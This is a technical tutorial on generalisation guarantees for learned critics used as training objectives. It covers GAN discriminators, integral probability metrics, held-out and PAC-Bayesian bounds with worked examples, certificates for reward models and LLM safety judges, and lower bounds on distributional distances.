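# Generalisation guarantees for learned critics and discriminators used as training objectives

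## What is a learned critic, and what does it mean for one to generalise?

A learned critic is a neural network whose score on another model's outputs serves as that model's training objective. Engineers use one when they can collect examples of good outputs, or people's judgements of outputs, but cannot write down a formula for what makes an output good. The model being trained is called the generator. A critic that classifies samples as real or generated is usually called a discriminator. A critic fitted to human preferences between a language model's answers is called a reward model, and in that setting the generator is usually called a policy.

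Critics learn from finite samples. Roughly, a critic generalises when what holds for its scores on the sample also holds, to within a stated margin, on fresh data from the same source. A generalisation bound is a theorem that gives a margin that holds with high probability. The definition is rough because it leaves open which of several quantities must stay within the margin, and because "the same source" is hard to apply when half of the critic's data comes from a generator that changes at every step.

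### The adversarial training loop

The standard example is the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. A generator $G$ turns a vector of random noise $z$ into a sample $G(z)$, say an image. A discriminator $D$ maps an image to a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the image is real. One round of training goes like this:

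1. Draw a batch of real images $x$ and a batch of noise vectors $z$, and run the noise through $G$.
2. Adjust the parameters of $D$ to raise the batch average of $\log D(x) + \log(1 - D(G(z)))$.
3. Draw new noise and adjust the parameters of $G$ to lower the average of $\log(1 - D(G(z)))$, following the gradient back through $D$.

The generator $G$ gets information about the real images only through the gradient in step 3, so if $D$ has fitted a chance feature of its training sample, that feature becomes part of the objective $G$ optimises.

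For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator is $D^*(x) = p(x)/(p(x)+q(x))$, where $p$ and $q$ are the densities of real and generated images. An image three times as likely under the real distribution as under the generated one gets 0.75, and when the two distributions coincide every image gets 0.5. Training does not reach this optimum. Running step 2 to completion in every round would take too much computation, and on a finite dataset it would overfit, so Goodfellow and colleagues alternated a few discriminator steps (one, in their experiments) with each generator step. That keeps $D$ near its optimum only as long as $G$ changes slowly.

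The loop is still in use, often as a late stage of training. *Stable Audio 3* (2026) alternates generator and discriminator updates to turn a pretrained audio model into one that generates in a single step. *Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion* (2026) adds a discriminator's score to the ordinary loss of an image diffusion model, a generator that produces pictures by removing noise in stages. GAN objectives are also common in distillation, where engineers compress a slow many-step diffusion model into a fast one. *High-Fidelity Two-Step Image Generation via Teacher-Aligned End-to-End Distillation* (2026) uses synthetic images from an eight-step teacher model as its "real" images, and *ROAD* (2026) describes an earlier system, LADD, that does the same. Any guarantee about the critic is therefore relative to the data that engineers choose to treat as real.

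### Distances that critics define

Write $P$ for the real distribution and $Q$ for the generator's. If a critic $f$ gives real samples a higher score on average, the two distributions differ, and $\mathbb{E}_P f - \mathbb{E}_Q f$ is one measure of by how much. The largest such difference over a whole class $\mathcal{F}$ of critics is an integral probability metric, or IPM:

$$d_{\mathcal F}(P,Q) = \sup_{f \in \mathcal F} \left| \mathbb{E}_P f - \mathbb{E}_Q f \right|.$$

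Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009) studied this family in *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification*. Different choices of $\mathcal F$ give quite different distances.

If $\mathcal F$ contains every measurable function with values in $[0,1]$, the result is total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ assign to any one event. It ranges from 0 to 1. (Sriperumbudur and colleagues use functions with values in $[-1,1]$, which doubles every distance.) If $\mathcal F$ contains every 1-Lipschitz function, meaning one whose values at any two inputs differ by no more than the distance between them, the result is the Wasserstein-1 distance. This is the smallest possible total of mass times distance moved when probability mass is shifted to turn one distribution into the other.

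To see how total variation and Wasserstein-1 differ, let $P$ give the points 0, 1 and 2 on a line probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and let $Q$ give them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The total variation is 0.3, and a critic that scores 1 at the point 0 and 0 elsewhere attains it. The Wasserstein-1 distance is 0.6, because a mass of 0.3 has to move a distance of 2. The critic $f(x) = -x$ attains it, with a mean of $-0.7$ under $P$ and $-1.3$ under $Q$.

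When a generator learns by following the gradient of a distance between distributions, it matters a good deal whether that distance reflects how far apart they lie. In *Wasserstein GAN*, Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017) took $P$ to be uniform on a vertical line segment and $Q$ to be uniform on the same segment shifted sideways by $\theta$. The Wasserstein-1 distance is $|\theta|$, which shrinks steadily as the segments approach each other. Total variation is 1 for every nonzero $\theta$, so its gradient there is zero and doesn't indicate which way the generator should move.

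The Wasserstein GAN algorithm approximates the Wasserstein distance with a neural network, clipping each weight to $[-0.01, 0.01]$ to limit how steep the function can be and updating the network five times for every generator step. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) explains that this network is called a critic because it is not trained to classify. Networks of one fixed architecture are a far smaller class than all Lipschitz functions, and the integral probability metric (IPM) over such a class is called the neural net distance.

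The original GAN objective belongs to a neighbouring family, the f-divergences. For a convex function $\varphi$ with $\varphi(1)=0$, the divergence is $D_\varphi(P\|Q) = \mathbb{E}_Q[\varphi(p/q)]$. Taking $\varphi(u) = u\log u$ gives the KL divergence, the expected log density ratio $\mathbb{E}_P[\log(p/q)]$, measured in nats. The Jensen–Shannon divergence averages the KL divergences of $P$ and of $Q$ from their equal mixture, and with an optimal discriminator the GAN objective equals twice this quantity minus $\log 4$. Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka (2016), in *f-GAN*, trained generators on f-divergences in general by way of the inequality

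$$D_\varphi(P\|Q) \ge \sup_{T \in \mathcal F} \left( \mathbb{E}_P T - \mathbb{E}_Q\, \varphi^*(T) \right),$$

where $\varphi^*$ is the convex conjugate of $\varphi$. A limited class of critics therefore yields only a lower bound on the divergence. When they fitted a Gaussian to a mixture of Gaussians, the learned objective came out below the exact best-fit value for all five divergences they tried, narrowly for KL (0.2801 against 0.2831) and by more for the Jeffrey divergence (0.5151 against 0.5705). Total variation is the only non-trivial distance that is both an IPM and an f-divergence, as Sriperumbudur and colleagues proved, so results about one family do not carry over to the other for free.

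### Average risk and the held-out bound

All these definitions use exact expectations, and in practice there are only samples. Let $\ell(f,z)$ be the loss of a fixed predictor $f$ on an example $z$, with values in $[0,1]$. The average risk is the expected loss on a fresh draw from a stated distribution $\mathcal D$, and the empirical risk is the mean loss on $n$ examples:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal D}\,\ell(f,z), \qquad \hat R(f) = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \ell(f,z_i).$$

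For a discriminator, $z$ is an image with its label, "real" or "generated", and the loss is 1 when the discriminator gets the label wrong. $\mathcal D$ is an even mixture of $P$ and $Q$, so the distribution that defines the risk depends on the generator.

The simplest guarantee needs held-out data, meaning examples that played no part in fitting or choosing the critic, and these examples must be independent draws from $\mathcal D$. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, calls independence the only unverifiable assumption in his model, and the strength of every result depends on it. A test set that contains near-duplicate images or multiple frames from one video violates this assumption.

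With both conditions in place, the bound takes a few lines. Gorriz (2026), in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*, derives it from the exponential moment of the gap $R - \hat R$. Hoeffding's lemma, applied to an average of $n$ independent losses in $[0,1]$, gives

$$\mathbb{E}\, e^{\lambda (R-\hat R)} \le e^{\lambda^2/(8n)} \quad \text{for every } \lambda > 0.$$

Markov's inequality turns this into a tail probability, $\Pr(R - \hat R \ge t) \le e^{\lambda^2/(8n) - \lambda t}$. The right-hand side is smallest at $\lambda = 4nt$, where it equals $e^{-2nt^2}$. Set that equal to a tolerated failure probability $\delta$ and solve for $t$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

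$$R(f) \le \hat R(f) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Suppose a critic misclassifies 30% of 10,000 fresh examples, and take $\delta = 0.05$. Then $\ln 20 \approx 3.00$, the square root is 0.0122, and the average risk is at most 0.312 with 95% confidence. With 100 examples the margin would be 0.122. The formula does not depend on the size of the network. The 95% refers to the random draw of the test set, so at most about one test set in twenty would underestimate the average risk by more than the margin.

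Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the losses, so it is somewhat loose for plain error counts. Langford recommends inverting the binomial distribution exactly, which lowers the bound from 0.312 to about 0.308. The improvement is much larger for a very accurate critic. If a critic makes no errors on 10,000 examples, the exact method shows that its risk is at most 0.0003, while the Hoeffding formula gives 0.012.

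The same calculation on the training data would be wrong. A critic that memorises every training image with its label and guesses on all other images has a training error of 0 and an average risk of 0.5, yet the formula would give an upper bound of 0.012 on its risk. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) attributes the mistake to the order of the quantifiers. For each fixed critic, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of drawing a sample on which that critic's error is misleadingly low. These samples differ from critic to critic, so the inequality does not rule out a training procedure that uses the sample to choose a critic whose error on it is misleadingly low.

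Choosing among critics on the test set is a milder form of the same mistake, and it has a known price. For 100 checkpoints saved before anyone looks at the test data, dividing $\delta$ by 100 makes the bound hold for all of them at once, and the margin goes from 0.0122 to 0.0195. A neural network class is infinite, so counting no longer works. Rademacher complexity replaces the count. For a class $\mathcal H$ of functions and a sample $z_1,\dots,z_m$ it is

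$$\mathfrak R_m(\mathcal H) = \mathbb{E} \left[\sup_{h\in\mathcal H} \frac1m \sum_{i=1}^m \sigma_i h(z_i)\right],$$

where each $\sigma_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ by a fair coin toss and the expectation runs over both the tosses and the sample. It measures how well the class can correlate with pure noise. For functions with values in $[0,1]$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $h$ in the class satisfies

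$$\mathbb{E}\,h \le \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m h(z_i) + 2\,\mathfrak R_m(\mathcal H) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

Some papers include the factor 2 in the definition, so constants need checking before they are compared. A class with a single member has complexity 0, and the bound reduces to the held-out bound. A class flexible enough to match any pattern of signs has complexity 1/2, which makes the bound exceed 1. Such a bound is vacuous, because the quantity it bounds is known to be at most 1 without any data. PAC-Bayesian bounds instead account for the choice of critic by measuring how far a learned distribution over critics is from one fixed in advance.

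### What a guarantee could be about

A held-out test certifies the error of one trained critic. Often nobody measures anything else, though most people who train a generator want to know more than that.

The generator is minimising the value of the objective, and in the IPM case that value is a supremum over all critics in the class. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, define generalisation for this quantity. If $\hat P$ and $\hat Q$ are finite samples from the two distributions, the objective generalises with error $\varepsilon$ when

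$$\left| d(P,Q) - d(\hat P,\hat Q) \right| \le \varepsilon$$

with high probability. Testing one critic on fresh data does not establish this. It puts a floor under the distance, but some other network in the class may separate $P$ from $Q$ better. Control of the supremum needs a statement about every critic in $\mathcal F$ at once, which is what the Rademacher bound provides when $h$ is the critic's score instead of its loss.

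Knowing the exact value of the training objective does not tell us how good the generator is. *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) points out that if the training distance is also used to measure success, small critic classes look good because the test is easier. In the extreme case, the class contains only constant functions. The distance is then always zero, on both samples and populations, so it generalises perfectly but gives no information about the generator.

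In *Comparison of Maximum Likelihood and GAN-based training of Real NVPs*, Danihelka, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues (2017) found that doing well on a training objective does not guarantee quality by other measures. They trained a generator architecture with a computable exact probability density on small images of faces, once by maximum likelihood and once against a Wasserstein critic. The critic-trained generator produced more coherent faces. But the maximum-likelihood version needed 4.27 bits per dimension to encode held-out faces, while the critic-trained version needed more than the 8 bits required by a uniform distribution over pixel values, because it had concentrated its probability in a region of almost no volume. The critic's distance does not determine which generator is better, since that depends on what the generator is for.

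Reward models fit the definition of a critic, though their score is not a distance between distributions. A reward model assigns a number to a single response, and the policy is trained to maximise the average of that number over its own responses, usually with a penalty for moving away from the initial policy. This objective involves no supremum over critics. The held-out bound still applies if the loss is 1 when the reward model ranks a pair of responses differently from the human rater, and 0 otherwise. If they disagree on 30% of 10,000 fresh, independent pairs, the upper bound on the expected disagreement rate is again 0.312. This bound may not hold for the policy's responses, which need not resemble the test pairs.

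Every bound so far concerns a fixed $\mathcal D$, but in adversarial training the generated half of $\mathcal D$ changes. Danihelka and colleagues observe that the data distribution is stationary while the generator's changes quickly, so the critic needs retraining. Suppose the error of 0.30 consists of 20% of real images rejected and 40% of generated images accepted. The generator then takes steps along the critic's gradient until 60% of its images are accepted. The same critic's average risk is now 0.40. The certificate of 0.312 is still correct for the earlier generator, but it does not apply to the updated one.

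The distribution of real data, $P$, can also change, usually after training. An engineer who reuses the discriminator on photographs from a new camera has changed $P$, and the 20% was measured on the old $P$.

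## How does a PAC-Bayesian bound certify a trained critic's average error?

A PAC-Bayesian bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") can certify a critic's average error using the same examples that trained it, whereas a held-out bound needs examples that were not used in training. In its usual form, the PAC-Bayesian bound applies to a critic with partly random weights, and it loosens as training moves the distribution of those weights away from one fixed in advance.

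An engineer fixes a distribution $\pi$ over critics, called the prior, before looking at the data, and chooses another distribution $\rho$, called the posterior, after training. The names come from Bayesian statistics, but Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds*, point out that the posterior can be any distribution over critics and need not come from Bayes' rule. A random critic draws fresh weights from $\rho$ for every example it scores, so its average risk is $R(\rho) = \mathbb{E}_{f\sim\rho} R(f)$ and its error on the sample is $\hat R(\rho) = \mathbb{E}_{f\sim\rho} \hat R(f)$.

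McAllester proved the first theorems of this kind in the late 1990s, and Maurer (2004), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, tightened the logarithmic term. For losses in $[0,1]$ and $n \ge 8$ independent examples, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every posterior $\rho$ satisfies

$$R(\rho) \le \hat R(\rho) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi) + \ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The inequality holds for all posteriors at once, so the engineer may choose $\rho$ after looking at the data. The KL divergence replaces the number of checkpoints used in the bound for a finite set. If $\pi$ is uniform over 100 checkpoints and $\rho$ puts all its weight on one of them, the divergence is $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$. On 10,000 examples with $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is then 0.025, a little worse than the 0.0195 from dividing $\delta$ by 100. Unlike the number of checkpoints, the KL divergence can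 stay finite when the class of critics is infinite.

### The proof

Hoeffding's inequality does not apply directly to $\rho$ because $\rho$ depends on the sample. The proof therefore replaces $\rho$ with $\pi$, which does not depend on the sample, and uses the KL divergence to account for the replacement.

1. *Change of measure.* For any bounded function $g$ on critics and any $\rho$,
$$\mathbb{E}_{f\sim\rho}\, g(f) \le \mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi) + \ln \mathbb{E}_{f\sim\pi}\, e^{g(f)}.$$
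This is the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, proves it in one line. Let $\pi_g$ be the prior reweighted in proportion to $e^{g}$. Then $\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi_g)$ equals the right-hand side minus the left, and a KL divergence is never negative.

2. *An exponential moment.* Take $g(f) = n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat R(f)\|R(f))$, where $\mathrm{kl}(q\|p) = q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$ is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities $q$ and $p$. For one fixed critic, Maurer proved that the average of $e^{g(f)}$ over samples is at most $2\sqrt n$. By convexity, losses of exactly 0 or 1 are the worst case. For those losses he wrote the average as a sum over the possible numbers of errors, and the true error rate cancels out of it, leaving a quantity that depends only on $n$. Since $\pi$ does not depend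 on the sample, the same limit holds after averaging over $f\sim\pi$ as well.

3. *Markov's inequality.* A non-negative quantity exceeds $1/\delta$ times its mean with probability at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the sample, $\mathbb{E}_{f\sim\pi}\,e^{g(f)} \le 2\sqrt n/\delta$. This event does not involve $\rho$, which is why one $\delta$ covers every posterior.

4. *Combination.* Put step 3 into step 1 and divide by $n$. Since $\mathrm{kl}$ is convex, averaging its arguments over $\rho$ can only make it smaller, and therefore
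$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat R(\rho)\,\|\,R(\rho)\big) \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi) + \ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{n}.$$
Pinsker's inequality, $\mathrm{kl}(q\|p) \ge 2(p-q)^2$, turns this into the square-root form.

The inequality in step 4 is tighter than the square-root version, but it has to be solved numerically for $R(\rho)$. The gain is largest when the training error is small. With a KL divergence of 200 and no training errors on 10,000 examples, step 4 bounds the error at 0.021, while the square-root version bounds it at 0.102.

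### A discriminator with noisy weights

Suppose an engineer trains a discriminator on $n = 10{,}000$ labelled images, tossing a fair coin each time to decide whether to draw a real image or run a frozen generator. Let the prior be a Gaussian centred on the initial weights $w_0$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate, and the posterior a Gaussian centred on the trained weights $w$ with standard deviation $s$. For $d$ weights,

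$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi) = \frac{\|w-w_0\|^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac d2\left[\frac{s^2}{\sigma^2} + \ln\frac{\sigma^2}{s^2} - 1\right].$$

If $s = \sigma$, the bracket is zero and the divergence doesn't depend on the number of weights. With $\sigma = 0.05$ and trained weights at distance 1 from their starting values, the divergence is $1/0.005 = 200$. If the noisy discriminator misclassifies 30% of its training images and $\delta = 0.05$, then $\ln(200/0.05) \approx 8.3$, the square root of $208.3/20{,}000$ is 0.102, and the average error is at most 0.402. (Solving the tighter inequality gives 0.398.) A held-out test on 10,000 further images with the same error rate would give a bound of 0.312.

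The number of weights still matters indirectly. In a network with a million weights, noise of 0.05 in each adds a random vector of length about 50, fifty times the distance that training covered. The error has to stay at 0.30 with that much noise added. Using less noise in the posterior than in the prior greatly loosens the bound. At $s = 0.9\sigma$, the bracket alone contributes about 10,400 nats, and the bound exceeds 1.

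The same theorem applies to how often a reward model disagrees with human raters. *VRM* (2026) bounds this rate using a posterior over latent variables, the intermediate quantities from which its reward model computes a score. *Reward Model Generalization for Compute-Aware Test-Time Reasoning* (2025) states the bound for a distribution over the reward model's parameters, with $\ln(n/\delta)$ and $2(n-1)$ in place of the terms above. These terms change the result of the worked example from 0.402 to 0.403.

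### What the looser bound buys

The comparison between 0.402 and 0.312 assumes that another 10,000 labelled examples exist. Without them, a held-out test has to take its examples from the training set, whereas a PAC-Bayesian bound leaves all of them available for training. This matters most where labels are scarce, as human judgements of safety or preference often are. But setting aside just 2,000 of the 10,000 images gives a held-out margin of 0.027, and a PAC-Bayesian bound on all 10,000 needs a KL divergence below about 7 nats to match it. The held-out test therefore usually gives the tighter bound, unless the extra training data make the critic much better.

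The engineer can also minimise the bound itself, since it holds for every $\rho$. For a related version, $R(\rho) \le \hat R(\rho) + \lambda/(8n) + (\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi) + \ln(1/\delta))/\lambda$ with $\lambda$ fixed in advance, the exact minimiser is the prior reweighted in proportion to $e^{-\lambda\hat R(f)}$. That distribution is impractical to work with for a neural network, so Dziugaite and Roy, whose 2017 work Alquier describes, restricted $\rho$ to Gaussians and minimised the bound by stochastic gradient descent, replacing the error count with a smooth upper bound. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, they certified error rates between 0.16 and 0.22 for networks whose actual error was about 0.03. These were the first non-vacuous bounds for deep networks. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues later certified an error rate of 0.0279 on the same data, with a test error of 0.02.

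### From a random critic to a single one

A generator normally trains against one fixed set of critic weights, and the theorem does not certify any single set. For example, the average error would be 0.402 if half of the draws from $\rho$ had an error of 0.804 and the other half had no error.

One option is a majority vote, which gives each image the label that most noisy copies of the critic choose. The vote can be wrong only where at least half of the copies are wrong, so its error is at most twice $R(\rho)$. Here that limit is 0.804, which is worse than guessing. Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026) note in *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* that the factor of two ignores the fact that different copies err on different examples, which is what makes voting useful. A convex loss avoids the factor of two. Under the Brier loss, for example, which is the squared difference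 between the critic's predicted probability and the true label, a critic that averages the probabilities of its noisy copies does at least as well as the copies do on average, so the original bound covers it.

In *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds*, Viallard, Germain and colleagues (2021) call the usual conversion "loose and costly" and instead certify one critic drawn once from $\rho$. The simplest such bound, which Bastian and colleagues attribute to an earlier paper by Rivasplata and co-authors, replaces the KL divergence with the log density ratio $\ln(\rho(f)/\pi(f))$ at the drawn weights. In the Gaussian example, this log ratio has mean 200 and standard deviation 20. A draw two standard deviations above the mean has a log ratio of 240 nats, and if its training error is also 0.30, its certified error is 0.411.

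The numerical loss is small, but the guarantee also becomes weaker in kind, because it holds for one training procedure fixed in advance, with probability $1-\delta$ over the sample and the draw together. It no longer applies if an engineer redraws until the ratio looks favourable. Viallard and colleagues use a Rényi divergence, which depends on the whole posterior and so is the same for every draw. At order 2, the divergence is 400 in this example and the bound is 0.444.

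### Priors learned on part of the data

Most of the 200 nats arise because the initial weights are a poor guess at the trained weights. A better prior would be centred near the trained critic, but it must not depend on the examples used to evaluate the bound. The standard remedy is to split the sample. The engineer trains the centre of the prior on 5,000 images, trains the posterior on all 10,000, and evaluates $\hat R(\rho)$ and the bound on the 5,000 not used to train the prior's centre.

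Halving $n$ makes each nat of KL divergence add more to the bound, so splitting the sample tightens the bound only if the divergence falls far enough, in this case below about 96. If it falls to 20 and the error on the second half is still 0.30, the bound improves from 0.402 to 0.353. In the extreme case, the engineer does all the training on the first half and sets $\rho = \pi$. The divergence is then zero, and the result is a held-out test with a slightly larger logarithm. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues obtained their MNIST certificates by splitting the sample.

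Dziugaite and Roy showed that the prior can be fitted on the full sample if the fitting procedure is differentially private, meaning that replacing any one example barely changes the distribution of its output. Their theorem adds a term to the bound that grows with how much that distribution may change.

### Compression priors and very large networks

A Gaussian prior gives any exact set of weights probability zero, so a posterior concentrated on a single critic has an infinite KL divergence from it. To avoid this with compression, we can fix a decoding program in advance and give each critic a prior probability of at least $2^{-b}$, where $b$ is the length in bits of a self-delimiting code from which the program can rebuild the critic. A posterior that puts all its probability on that critic then has a divergence of at most $b\ln 2$ nats, so the bound covers a single deterministic critic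 without noise or a derandomising step.

200 nats is about 290 bits, enough to describe eighteen 16-bit numbers. Describing a network with a million weights, each $+1$ or $-1$, takes a million bits, or 693,000 nats, which gives a margin of 5.9 on 10,000 examples. Large networks can be certified because the code only has to describe the change from a pretrained model. The pretrained model is part of the decoder and adds nothing to the code length, provided that it was not trained on the examples used in the bound.

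Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, apply this to language models that judge whether another model's response is safe. Their judges monitor outputs, but the mathematics would be the same for a judge whose score trains the generator, as long as the generator stays fixed. They start from existing safety classifiers and train a very small update. In one configuration for Llama-Guard-3-8B, the update is one 2-bit number in each of 32 layers, or 64 bits in all. Each layer also needs a 16-bit scale factor to convert the stored value back into a weight, which adds 512 bits. Sharing one scale factor across all layers cuts the total from 576 bits to 80. On 10,000 examples, with the overhead for a self-delimiting code, that would shrink the square-root margin from 0.145 to 0.060.

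The shared scale gave the tightest certificate in all 40 combinations of five safety classifiers, four benchmarks and two loss functions. Lamb and colleagues also found that the complexity of the update affected tightness more than the size of the underlying model did. A held-out test would not have shown this, because its margin depends only on the number of test examples and the error on them.

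In July 2026, Zhu, Alur and Kang used the same technique to derive bounds for models trained by reinforcement learning, in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, on tasks where a program checks the answer, for instance by running unit tests. Their result bounds the accuracy of the trained model and not the error of a learned critic, because the checking program is fixed rather than fitted to data.

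They first trained a teacher with an ordinary low-rank update, which is far too large to certify. They then trained a student to imitate the teacher on the student's own outputs, using an update of only 3,984 numbers, and rounded each number to one of five values. The rounded updates could be described in 3,426 to 7,987 bits. The teacher's size does not enter the bound, because the theorem holds however the final model is found. To handle the randomness of text generation, they treated each response as a deterministic function of the prompt and random noise whose distribution does not depend on the model.

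In mathematics, the description is 7,726 bits (5,355 nats) long, but the main margin is only 0.077 because there are 456,285 training prompts. Estimating the model's accuracy from 64 responses to each of 4,096 sampled prompts raises the total margin to about 0.109. Across the four domains (mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries), the certified accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above that of the model before training. When Zhu and colleagues skipped the teacher and trained the small update directly, the bounds dropped by 15% on average. With a standard low-rank update on the 4-billion-parameter model, the bounds were vacuous.

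### What the theorem assumes

The theorem rests on four conditions:

- The $n$ examples are independent draws.
- The loss lies in a known bounded range, here $[0,1]$. Classification error satisfies this, and the raw score of a Wasserstein critic in general does not.
- The prior does not depend on the examples in the bound.
- The sample and the average risk refer to the same fixed distribution $\mathcal D$.

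Rivasplata and colleagues show that the change of measure and Markov's inequality don't require independence, a bounded loss or a data-free prior. These three assumptions are used to control the exponential moment in step 2, so dropping any of them requires another way to control it. Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2026) do this for control policies in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, where successive states of a trajectory depend on each other. Instead of assuming independence within a trajectory, their bound uses a limit on its mixing time, the number of steps after which the system's state barely depends on where it started.

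Once the generator trains against the certified critic, the last condition fails, because the critic has helped to shape the distribution of the new outputs. More examples from the old generator would not help. If the critic still rejects 20% of real images but now accepts 90% of generated ones, its error is 0.55, well above the certified bound of 0.402.

Fresh labelled examples from the updated generator allow a new certificate for that generator, but this certificate also lapses when training resumes. The bound's other conditions must still hold. Pooling outputs saved from many stages of training breaks independence, because the later generators learned from critics trained on the earlier outputs. Using the current critic as the new prior while reusing the real images it trained on breaks the condition on the prior.

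## Does a bound on the critic's error also bound the distance it reports?

An upper bound on the critic's error gives only a lower bound on the distance between the real and generated distributions. It cannot show that the distributions are close, which is what someone training a generator hopes to establish.

### From classification error to total variation

Suppose a discriminator rejects a fraction $a$ of real images and accepts a fraction $b$ of generated ones. Let $h(x)$ be 1 where it answers "real" and 0 elsewhere. The mean of $h$ is $1-a$ under $P$ and $b$ under $Q$. With real and generated images in equal proportion, the error is $R(f) = (a+b)/2$, and so

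$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) \ge \mathbb{E}_P h - \mathbb{E}_Q h = 1 - a - b = 1 - 2R(f).$$

The inequality follows from the definition of total variation, since $h$ takes values in $[0,1]$. The held-out bound of 0.312 on the discriminator's error therefore implies that the total variation is at least 0.376, and the PAC-Bayesian bound of 0.402 implies that it is at least 0.196. The second figure holds without certifying any single set of weights, because each noisy copy of the critic gives a valid lower bound and so the average over copies is also valid.

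The classes must be balanced, and *Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets* (2020) states this assumption in its proof of the same inequality. If 90% of the test images were real, a discriminator that always answered "real" would have an error of 0.1, and the formula would give a total variation of at least 0.8 even for two identical distributions.

The best possible classifier answers "real" wherever $p(x) \ge q(x)$. Its error is $R^* = \frac12\int \min(p,q) = \frac12 - \frac12\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$. From this, Tao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance*, derive the exact shortfall of the lower bound:

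$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) - \big(1-2R(f)\big) = 2\big(R(f) - R^*\big).$$

The difference $R(f)-R^*$ is the critic's excess risk. A generalisation bound limits $R(f)$ but gives no information about $R^*$.

### From log loss to Jensen–Shannon divergence

A discriminator's probabilities give more information than its yes-or-no answers. Its log loss $L$ is the average of $-\ln D(x)$ on real images and $-\ln(1-D(x))$ on generated ones, again with balanced classes. *Connecting Jensen–Shannon and Kullback-Leibler Divergences* (Dorent, Golland and Wells, 2025) relates this loss to the Jensen–Shannon divergence by treating the label as a coin toss.

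1. Toss a fair coin $Z$ and draw $X$ from $P$ or $Q$ accordingly. The Jensen–Shannon divergence equals the mutual information between $X$ and $Z$, which is the amount by which seeing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Z$. Before seeing $X$ the uncertainty is $\ln 2$, so $\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \ln 2 - H(Z|X)$, where $H(Z|X)$ is the average uncertainty that remains.
2. A discriminator that reported the true probabilities would have a log loss of exactly $H(Z|X)$. Any other discriminator pays an extra $\Delta$, the average KL divergence from the true label probabilities to the reported ones.
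3. Hence $\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \ln 2 - L + \Delta$, and since $\Delta \ge 0$, $\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) \ge \ln 2 - L$.

A held-out log loss of 0.60 suggests a divergence of at least $0.693 - 0.600 = 0.093$ nats, before sampling error. Hoeffding's inequality can't bound that error directly, because log loss has no upper limit and a single confident mistake can be arbitrarily large. Clipping the discriminator's outputs to between 0.05 and 0.95 before the test fixes this. The loss then has a range of $\ln 19 \approx 2.94$, and the margin for sampling error on 10,000 examples is 0.036. If the clipped discriminator's loss is still 0.60, the certified lower bound on the divergence is 0.057 nats.

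In this example the plain error count does better. Replacing each output with 0.688 for the predicted label and 0.312 for the other gives a coarser discriminator. If the error is at most 0.312, its log loss is at most 0.621, which certifies 0.072 nats.

### The general rule

Log loss is a proper loss, meaning that a critic minimises it on average by reporting the true probability. Husain, De Bortoli and Nock (2026), in *Seasoning Generative Models for a Generalization Aftertaste*, set out the general link between such losses and f-divergences. Take the f-GAN inequality from Nowozin and colleagues and charge a critic $T$ a loss of $-T(x)$ on a real example and $\varphi^*(T(x))$ on a generated one. Its average loss $L_\varphi(T)$ then satisfies

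$$D_\varphi(P\|Q) \ge -2\,L_\varphi(T),$$

with equality for the best critic when the class is rich enough. Writing $T = \varphi'(\eta/(1-\eta))$, where $\eta$ is the reported probability that the example is real, makes the loss proper. Each choice of $\varphi$ therefore has its own loss. The Brier loss, for instance, corresponds to the divergence $\int (p-q)^2/(p+q)$, which runs from 0 to 2. An average Brier loss of 0.21 implies a value of at least 0.32, and no clipping is necessary because the loss already lies in $[0,1]$.

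A Wasserstein critic can also give a lower bound, using its scores directly instead of passing them through a loss function. If the network is 1-Lipschitz, the difference between its mean scores on $P$ and on $Q$ can't exceed the Wasserstein-1 distance. Weight clipping and similar methods control the Lipschitz constant only roughly, so the difference must be divided by a proven upper bound on that constant to give a lower bound on the distance.

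### Why an error near one half proves so little

Someone training a generator wants an upper bound on the distance between $Q$ and $P$, but the critic's error gives only a lower bound. For example, an error of 0.49 proves that the total variation is at least 0.02, but the true value could be as high as 1.

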